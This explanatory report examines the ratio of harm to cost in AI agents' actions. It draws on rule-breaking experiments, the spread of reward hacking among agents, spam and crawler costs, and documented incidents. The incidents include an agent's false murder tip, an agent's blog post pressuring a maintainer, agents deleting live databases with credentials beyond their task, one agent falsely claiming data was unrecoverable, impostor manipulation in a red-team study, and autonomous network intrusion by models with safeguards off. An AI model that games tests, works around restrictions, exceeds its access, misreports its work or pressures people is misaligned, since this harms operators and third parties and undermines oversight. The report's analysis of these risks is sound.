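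*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) comes closest to measuring harm without gain. It counted how often nine models broke a public promise in a way that hurt both themselves and the group. The average rate across six games was between 3% and 14%, but the paper doesn't report the ratio of harm to cost. The broken promises may reflect confusion more than spite, since the rate was zero for every model in the public goods game, where the best choice is easy to work out, and reached 53% for one model in a fishing game with a more complicated payoff.

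### When a fine lowers compliance

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether penalties deter models from breaking rules. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, so ignoring a rule that required the certificate saved $2,400. Some prompts also described how the state enforced the rule. The fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, $4,800 with a "possible" one or $7,200 with a "likely" one.

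Seven of the twelve language models complied less often when the prompt mentioned the small, unlikely fine than when it only stated the requirement. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. The other five models complied every time with or without the fine. The declines conflict with Becker's model, in which a fine can only make breaking a rule less attractive.

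| How the prompt described the rule | Average compliance | Least compliant model |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement, no fine mentioned | 98% | 83% |
| A requirement, with a small, unlikely fine | 84% | 34% |
| A neutral fact, no fine mentioned | 70% | 19% |
| Optional, with a large, likely fine | 73% | 18% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price for extra time. The word "unlikely" may also have suggested that nobody took the rule seriously. The experiment can't separate the effect of a penalty's probability from that of its size, since both rose together. It also doesn't give a ratio of harm to cost, because it puts no value on the environmental harm.

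Where a rule appears can matter as much as its wording. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave agents office tasks with a rule either in the user's instructions or in a document they found while working. The model gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when it came from the user and in 64.9% when it was in a document. All twelve models tested broke the rule more often when it was in a document.

Some agents also continued their harmful behavior after being penalized. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten agents competed for points by choosing what to post on online forums. Nine of them would have scored higher without their harmful posts. Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 205 points in the rounds after a forum removed one of its posts, but kept choosing harmful ones. The points measure the agent's loss but not the readers', so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of harm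 to cost either.

Some models can't exploit a lenient penalty even when prompted to. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), simulated merchants lost no reputation as long as complaints stayed below a threshold. Merchants told to lie as much as they could without reaching the threshold lied far too much, and their reputations collapsed.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The experiments measured cheating on programming tests, not harm to other agents, and didn't vary a price, but they show how quickly a group can change when its members see one another's work.

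Each agent had to write code for a problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents working alone cheated this way 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

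Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that they can learn the method from any cheat, accepted or not. An attack that one agent has worked out could spread as the videos on stealing Hyundais and Kias did, but programming tests alone are not enough to show this.

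Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. If the cheat had already been accepted in the record, however, 82% still cheated after a warning.

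### Points that buy nothing

A person who pays $1 to destroy someone else's money goes home with $1 less. A model told that an attack costs 1 token loses nothing it could have used after the game. It may still treat the token as valuable because people in similar texts do, or because its training rewarded high scores. How a model responds to a price in a game may therefore not predict whether it would avoid an attack that kept it from finishing its task.

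*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by the same number changed how models played, even though the ratios between payoffs stayed the same. Mistral Large defected more when the payoffs were larger. Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with payoffs a tenth of the usual size, seemed to misread the scale and maximised its penalties.

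Models' training data also includes writing about the classic games. Li and Shirado didn't tell their models how many rounds a repeated game would last, partly because a model might draw on published research showing that cooperation pays in such games. Teo argues that the Qwen models reproduced a typical response to a kind of game instead of working out the specific one they were given. The largest Qwen model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but it almost always kept contributing even when the prompt announced the final round. The purchasing task is less prone to this problem because it doesn't look like a textbook game.

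Finally, results go out of date quickly. The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* date from 2024 and early 2025, while Vaid's 2026 experiments included GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Models also differed in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a benchmark of 38 games in which, according to Teo, cooperation varied forty-eight-fold among 25 models.

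### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the ratio on unprovoked harm. To do that, a researcher would have to vary the cost and the harm separately. Suppose two agents have 200 points each, and an agent can pay a fee to destroy some of the other's points without gaining any. Three fees and three levels of harm give these ratios:

| Fee | Destroys 5 points | Destroys 25 points | Destroys 125 points |
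|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 5 points | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 25 points | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the nine combinations of fee and harm have a harm-to-fee ratio of 5. If agents attack equally often in all three, the ratio predicts their behaviour well. If they attack less when the fee and the harm are both larger, the size of the loss matters too. At a given fee, spiteful agents would attack more as the harm grows, while agents concerned for the victim would attack less.

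Each combination should have a one-sided version, in which the victim can't attack, and a two-sided version, in which either agent can disable the other by striking first. The difference between them would measure the effect of fear, which was much larger than the effect of price in the human experiments. Each version should also have an open and a hidden form, as in the joy-of-destruction game. That makes 36 conditions. With 100 trials of each condition in each of four wordings, a model would make 14,400 decisions or slightly more, far fewer than the 796,100 that Liu and colleagues collected from models and people.

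The points could be tool calls that the agent needs for an assigned job, such as repairing a program, so that every attack would make it more likely to fail at that job. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related experiment that would keep a rule fixed and vary the value of the agent's task, including values outside the range the agent encountered in training.

Such tests can show that attacks are rare but not that they never happen. If a model makes no attacks in 100 trials, its true attack rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent with 10,000 opportunities would attack about 300 times.

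## What deployed agents can do through email, forms and websites

An agent with an email account and a web browser may have thousands of opportunities a week to waste a stranger's time. Email addresses, contact forms and public websites accept requests from anyone, and the recipient does most of the work, because somebody has to read a message to find out whether it was worth reading. The agent doesn't need a stolen password or any special permission. (Agents that can delete files or spend money can do harm of another kind.)

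### What an action costs and who pays

A provider runs the language model and charges for its use. An operator sets up the agent, pays the provider and owns the agent's accounts. A user gives the agent a task, and the model chooses each step. One person is often both operator and user, and an AI company that tests its own model is provider, operator and user.

| Part of the cost | Who bears it | How it could affect the model's choice |
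|---|---|---|
| Model usage, usually charged by the amount of text | The operator, or the provider if the operator pays a flat monthly fee | A spending limit that the agent can see |
| Fees for email, hosting and other services | The operator | A price in the instructions |
| Rate limits, such as 500 emails a day | The user, whose task takes longer | An error message when the agent reaches the limit |
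| Expected sanction, such as a closed account, a lawsuit or bad publicity | The operator, and sometimes the provider | A warning in the instructions, or earlier training |

Of these, only the rate limit stops the agent without anyone having to instruct it. A fee restrains the agent only if its instructions or training make it take the fee into account. Suppose an operator tells an agent to fill a conference hall and checks the bill a week later, after the agent has sent 5,000 invitations at a cent each. The $50 bill may make the operator more careful next time, but it didn't affect the agent's decision to send any of the invitations.

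A sanction takes even longer to have an effect, because a recipient has to complain, somebody has to trace the message to the operator, and the operator has to care enough to change the instructions. If an agent's harm-to-cost ratio includes the expected sanction, it describes the operator's incentives, and it predicts the agent's behaviour only as far as the operator passes those incentives on to the agent.

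### A one-cent message that takes five minutes to read

Suppose an agent sends a message that costs one cent in model usage, and the recipient spends five minutes on it before realising it is useless. If the recipient's time is worth $30 an hour, the loss is $2.50 and the ratio of harm to cost is 250, five times that of the slashed net. With $100, the operator can send 10,000 messages and use up 833 hours of other people's time. If only one recipient in ten opens the message, the ratio is 25.

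The cost side is falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. If the harm per message stays the same, the effect on the ratio depends on what else the sender has to pay:

| What the sender pays today | Ratio today | After one year | After two years |
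|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent for model usage | 250 | 3,250 | 42,250 |
| 0.8 cents for model usage and a sending fee of 0.2 cents | 250 | 956 | 1,221 |
| 1 cent for model usage and an expected sanction of 1 cent | 125 | 232 | 249 |

The sanction in the last row could be a 1 in 100,000 chance per message of losing an account worth $1,000. Even this small risk keeps the ratio below 250, however cheap the model becomes. As the cost of using the model approaches zero, the ratio depends almost entirely on fees and sanctions.

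*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the price decline ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Operators may instead keep spending the same amount and use a better model. Each message then still costs a cent, but it may be more convincing and take longer to dismiss.

A provider could make harmful actions harder by limiting what its customers' agents do, but an operator can avoid those limits by running a freely available model. Writing a plausible email doesn't require the latest model, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading ones.

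### Spam as a baseline

Sending email has cost almost nothing for decades, and spam shows how much harm this allows. In the published version of their paper, Reiley and Rao put the yearly cost of spam at almost $20 billion and the gross revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise at about $200 million. That is about $100 of harm per dollar of revenue, although an earlier draft described the ratio as harm per dollar of profit. Spammers who stay in business presumably spend less than they take in, so each dollar they spend does more than $100 of harm.

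The average spam email does very little harm because filters remove nearly all spam before anybody sees it. At about 100 billion spam emails a day, $20 billion of harm a year comes to roughly a twentieth of a cent per email. A message that takes someone five minutes to read does as much harm as about 4,500 average spam emails.

Much of the $20 billion pays for keeping spam out. A passage from the paper, quoted in the New Statesman, lists the costs of filtering services, more than five times the server capacity that email would otherwise need, wasted time, and real messages lost in junk folders. Reiley and Rao add that the total would be much higher if firms didn't invest in anti-spam technology.

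The figure is rough. The $20 billion is the cost to American firms and consumers in the paper's abstract, but the worldwide cost in the quoted passage. If it covers only Americans, the worldwide harm is larger and the ratio is above 100. But Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that some people want to receive commercial spam, so not every message is a loss.

AI agents may be harder to keep out than spammers were. Global email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer went offline in 2009, according to a summary of Reiley and Rao's paper, so a few senders were responsible for much of the problem. Agents, by contrast, have many separate operators. An agent can also write each recipient a different message that refers to that person's work, which gives a filter less repeated text to recognise.

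### Bug reports to curl

The best-documented burden from AI-written messages falls on the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has an estimated 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and the maintainers have to check whether it is real.

In July 2025, the project's lead developer wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each (Stenberg, 2025). That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work, worth $45 to $360 at $30 an hour. If a report costs $1 in model usage to produce, the ratio of harm to cost is between 45 and 360. About 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability.

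People had a financial reason to send reports even when they were unlikely to be right. Since 2019, curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each, so even a 1% chance of a reward was worth about $11. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but they could avoid this penalty by opening a new account. Stenberg thought many senders believed they were helping, which would make them harder to deter.

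The curl project then stopped paying rewards. The volume of reports doubled again after curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, but the reports were much better, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of a later post by Stenberg.

| Period | Reports | Share that were genuine vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 7 a week | About 15–16% |
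| Scan by Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% |

The share of genuine reports tripled, but the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities also rose, from about two a week to about six. Stenberg writes in his *curl up 2026 summary* that he was spending almost all his days on the reports and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. By autumn he reported that slop had practically disappeared since the spring and that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

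Better reports can make more work for maintainers than bad ones. They can't ignore a report of a real defect, and each confirmed vulnerability needs a fix, a published explanation and a search for when the mistake entered the code. The reports also tend to be hundreds of lines long. Because the content of the messages also changed, we can't assume here that harm per message stays constant as the model gets cheaper.

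It is also unclear how much of this counts as harm. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and one report revealed a flaw serious enough for the maintainers to bring forward a release. Handling the reports takes up the maintainers' time but makes billions of installations safer, and a ratio that counts only the maintainers' hours would leave out that benefit.

The scan in November shows how mixed such messages can be. The maintainers had signed up for a free service in which Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, searches important software for vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the first email listed 45 suspected vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created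 the vulnerability it described.

Changes in the senders' costs had no clear effect on how many reports curl received. In April 2026, the project went several days without a report, and Stenberg wondered in his weekly email of 24 April whether higher prices for using AI models might be the reason. By late May, it was receiving more than one a day. Refusing reports had a much larger effect. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July, and Stenberg, in a post published with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), recalls receiving only one, sent to his private address. He also belongs to other projects' security teams, which kept accepting reports and saw no real slowdown.

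### Crawlers and public websites

Crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, collect text and images for training AI models. Each request costs the crawler's owner almost nothing, but the website pays to serve it. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (April 2025), the foundation that runs Wikipedia reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of such programs.

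The average cost of a visit understates what crawlers cost Wikimedia. People tend to read the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which Wikimedia has to serve from its main data centres at greater expense. Automated programs accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. By these figures, an automated page view caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a human one.

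Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of its files in May 2024, costing it more than $5,000. The crawler's owner paid much less if it used a typical cloud service, since these usually charge for outgoing data but not for incoming data. This can happen without any intent to harm the website, and a careless owner may not notice that the crawler is downloading the same files repeatedly.

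### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account.

Anthropic, not a member of the public, had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No published account suggests that anyone asked for a false tip, and there is no sign that the model aimed to mislead the police. Filling in a form is an obvious task to think up for a page that has one.

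Anthropic's report covers several incidents and attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In another case, a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them. These incidents look more like errors than hostility. If so, the size of the harm did not affect what the models decided to do, and the ratio of harm to cost would not have predicted their behavior.

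The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. If a detective had spent two eight-hour days on it at $50 an hour, the loss would have been $800. That is 80,000 times the tip's cost of one cent, not counting any distress to the victim's family.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. Until then, no complaint from the police could have changed the instructions or the training. Anthropic has since said that it is changing how it trains its models to make such behaviour less likely.

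### Unwanted thank-you emails

In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, several agents with their own computers and email accounts work towards a shared goal. In December 2025, the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited email to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, to thank him for his work. Pike responded furiously in public.

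People set the goal and gave the agents email accounts, but the agent chose the recipient. The message was friendly, so neither spite nor private gain explains it. Reading an unwanted thank-you letter still wastes time, and Pike was angry partly because a machine had sent it.

The agents had caused similar trouble earlier. By the Village's own account, they sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of which contained errors or invented claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many emails never reached anyone. After Pike's complaint, Sage told the agents not to send unsolicited email, so the recipients' annoyance could now affect what the agents did next.

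### An attack on a software maintainer

The clearest case of an agent trying to pressure someone happened in February 2026. An account called MJ Rathbun offered a small code improvement to Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Shambaugh closed the request, and the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work continuously with little supervision. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib required a person to be involved in new contributions, and that he had reserved this task to help beginners learn. The agent's post was about 1,100 words long and included made-up details.

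Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where a site had linked directly to its post. He spent hours that day writing a reply. If he spent five hours, his time was worth $30 an hour, and the agent's post cost $1 to research and write, the ratio of harm to cost was 150, not counting any damage to his reputation.

The operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered or read the attack. The operator said they sent the agent messages of only a few words, often telling it to respond without asking. They had used a file to give the agent a personality. The file included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file and may have written some of these lines itself.

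Activity records support the claim that the agent worked alone. Shambaugh reports that it published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. But such records can't show whether somebody sent it an instruction during that time. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* is more sceptical about agents in general, and points out that much of the supposed AI activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from people.

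If the agent did act alone, its behaviour looks more like bargaining than spite. The post put pressure on a person who was blocking the agent's assigned task of getting code accepted. The agent later published an apology and made no further attacks, whereas an agent that valued harm for its own sake would have had little reason to stop.

The operator paid for the agent's model usage throughout, but may not have told the agent to limit it until after the incident. According to a later comment by the agent, that was when the operator first told it not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. Tokens are the pieces of text that providers charge for. Shambaugh found the comment confused and gives it little weight.

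### How often agents behave like this

We can't calculate a rate from these incidents because nobody knows how many forms, emails and blog posts agents submitted without trouble. One attack in 1,000 refusals would be alarming, while one in 100 million would suggest that agents almost never respond this way. The published cases are also a biased sample, because Pike and Shambaugh could recognise what had happened and had an audience. A small business that gets a false complaint from an agent may never find out who wrote it.

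Anthropic has published figures that partly indicate how often a more serious kind of incident occurs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for evaluations in which models had reached the open internet by mistake. The search found four cases, or about one in 120 million transcripts. But most of those models probably had no internet connection, so they couldn't have attacked a real website. To find out how often a model does harm when it can, an investigator would have to count only the transcripts in which the model was connected.

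## What deployed agents can do with permissions and credentials

Unwanted emails and forms mostly waste other people's time. An agent with its operator's credentials (the passwords and keys that identify an account to a computer system) can also destroy data or give it to strangers. A request to do so still costs about a cent, and the harm depends on what the account is allowed to do.

### One deletion request under different permissions

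Suppose a travel company asks an agent to delete an old test copy of its customer database, and the agent tries to delete the real one by mistake. The request costs one cent, but the real database holds 50,000 records that would cost $2 each to re-enter, and the company loses $1,000 for every hour without it.

| What the agent's key allows | What the company loses | Estimated loss | Ratio of harm to cost |
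|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting everything, including the backups | All the records and a day's business | $124,000 | 12,400,000 |
| Deleting everything except last night's backup | 200 new records and four hours' business | $4,400 | 440,000 |
| Deleting everything, but staff can undo it for 48 hours | One hour's business | $1,000 | 100,000 |
| Deleting up to 100 customer records per request, with no backup | 100 records | $200 | 20,000 |
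| Deleting only the test copy | At worst, half an hour of work to rebuild the test copy | $25 | 2,500 |

The highest ratio is about 5,000 times the lowest, even though the agent, its mistake and its costs are the same in every row. The narrowest key would also limit a hostile agent to $25 of damage.

A limit on records per request doesn't stop the agent from deleting all 50,000 records, because it could send 500 requests for $5. The limit helps mainly if somebody notices the first missing records and cancels the key. An undo window also depends on somebody noticing in time. Neither backups nor undo windows help if the agent sends the records to a stranger, since the company can't take them back.

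The company could also require an employee to confirm each deletion. If the employee catches nine out of ten mistakes, the expected loss under the broadest key falls from $124,000 to $12,400.

Here the company that pays for the agent also suffers the loss, so it has a much stronger reason to fix the problem than a spammer has to send less email.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, SaaStr, which runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. But Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, so an agent with permission to change the test data could also delete the live data.

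The agent then told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. Replit has since separated the two databases. According to Replit's documentation, its agent now reads live data through a copy it can't change.

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, lost two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to operate Terraform, a program that creates and deletes rented servers and databases according to a stored list. His own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how several small decisions combined:

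1. He added a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but sharing saved $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the list behind. Terraform therefore found no record of the existing servers and began to create new ones.
3. He stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old list to the new computer.
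4. Claude loaded the old list, which included the course platform, and ran a command that destroyed everything on it.

The command also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the data, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Faster technical support added about 10% to his hosting bill. Grigorev considers the incident his own fault and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

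In April 2026, an AI agent deleted data at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, and also disrupted the company's customers. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took one request and nine seconds.

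The volume contained the live database and its backups, and the latest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his account. He writes that Railway had no way to restrict keys. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a key to one project or environment, but admits that this option was not obvious. A key limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion. Neither account mentions a simple key that could change domains but not delete data.

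Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the API. Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered all of PocketOS's data.

Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The agent wrote this explanation after the deletion, so it may not describe the real cause. But a mistake is more plausible than hostility, as with the false murder tip.

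All three owners got their data back, but their cases don't show that most deletions are reversible. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive in public within ten minutes, and Grigorev paid for faster help. In both cases, the data survived because the provider had copies that the agent couldn't reach. An owner whose provider had no such copies would have lost far more.

### Small requests in a live test

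An agent with broad permissions also lowers the cost of doing harm for anybody who can send it a message. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the account that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Several requests from people who didn't own the agents led to disproportionate losses:

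| The request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Delete one email that contains a secret | The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its whole email setup |
| Send a list of recent emails, urgently | The agent sent details of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the requester |
| Accept ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each | The owner's email server stopped working |
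| Delete the agent's files, in messages from someone using the owner's display name | The agent deleted its memory and settings and gave the impostor administrative access |
| Warn everyone about a named person, again from an impostor | The agent emailed the false accusation to its entire contact list |

Before wiping its email setup, the agent twice asked for confirmation from the person who wanted the secret deleted, but not from the owner, who would lose the setup. The owner had to reinstall everything, and the secret still existed because the email remained on the provider's server.

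Suppose the impostor spent ten minutes persuading the agent to delete its files, and the owner needed two eight-hour days to rebuild them. If both people's time is worth $30 an hour, the attack cost the impostor $5 and the owner $480, a ratio of 96. The trick failed in the channel where the impostor had already been talking to the agent, because the agent checked the account number behind the name, but it worked in a new private channel. If the agent had lacked permission to change its settings and memory, the trick would have done little damage in either channel.

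The agents refused many other requests. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, and another refused to edit stored emails directly. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator commands. But some refusals were easy to get around. One agent wouldn't reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but sent the whole email containing the number when asked for the email.

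Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and did not estimate how often they occur. They ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent, and they placed no restrictions on the agents' tools. These cases therefore show what can happen under very broad permissions, but not what a careful operator should expect.

### What it costs to have an AI break in

A company can restrict its own agents' credentials, but someone else's agent may break in and obtain the access it needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the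 quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI had put strong security controls on this network and had not deliberately left a way in. But three conditions made the attack easier than it would normally be:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse to help with attacks.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A setup error gave the model more access at the start than AISI intended.

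Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even so, progress was fast. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, until April 2026.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of running some less capable models on The Last Ones, an attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the expert would cost $2,000, about 12 times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder network.

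| Model | Network | Cost of a run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 (median) | Completed every time |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | The Last Ones | About $85 | Completed only part of the attack |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | About $46 | Got about as far as Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | $1.19 | Got less far |

DeepSeek's run cost only $1.19, but the attack failed, so we can infer little from it about the price of a successful one. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the price of simpler parts of an attack has fallen much further than the price of a complete attack.

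Real targets may be harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on a range of real-world targets, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. It scored 52% on evasion challenges, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion matters because a real company may have people or software looking for intruders.

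Suppose a successful break-in costs the victim $200,000. The harm-to-cost ratio then depends on how often attempts succeed and whether the attacker risks punishment:

| The attacker's situation | Expected cost per successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds, with no risk of punishment | $168 | 1,190 |
| One attempt in ten succeeds, with no risk of punishment | $1,680 | 119 |
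| One attempt in ten succeeds, and each has a 0.5% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $500,000 | $26,680 | 7.5 |

Even a small risk of punishment limits the ratio of harm to cost, however cheap the model becomes, as with the one-cent messages. Falling prices therefore probably matter most to attackers the police can't reach.

Cheaper models also make smaller victims worth attacking. A criminal who expects to make $500 from attacking a small business wouldn't pay an expert $2,000 to do it, but might pay $168 for a model.

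The public version of the model is harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can still switch to an open model, and AISI found that the best of these were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at cyberattacks. If that gap holds, an open model as capable as Astra will be available by about the middle of 2027. But AISI measured the gap before the latest models came out and warns that open models may not match the recent jumps in ability as quickly.

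### Cheaper attacks and cheaper repairs

The same models help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws at that time.

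Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because some criminals may have used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out without it. Neither report gives the total number of attacks or the damage they did.

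The NCSC also said that attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, which suggests that defenders' main difficulty is applying fixes and basic precautions that already exist. Suppose 10,000 companies use a program that has a flaw. Finding the flaw costs $1,000, writing a fix costs $5,000, and installing the fix costs each company $25 in staff time, or $250,000 in total. An AI that made finding and fixing the flaw 90% cheaper would reduce the total cost of defence by only about 2%, while an attacker who used it to find the same flaw would save the full 90% on the search.

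If the program updated itself automatically, defenders would also get almost the full 90% saving. Cheaper AI therefore helps defenders most when one repair quickly reaches everybody, and attackers most when thousands of organisations must act separately.

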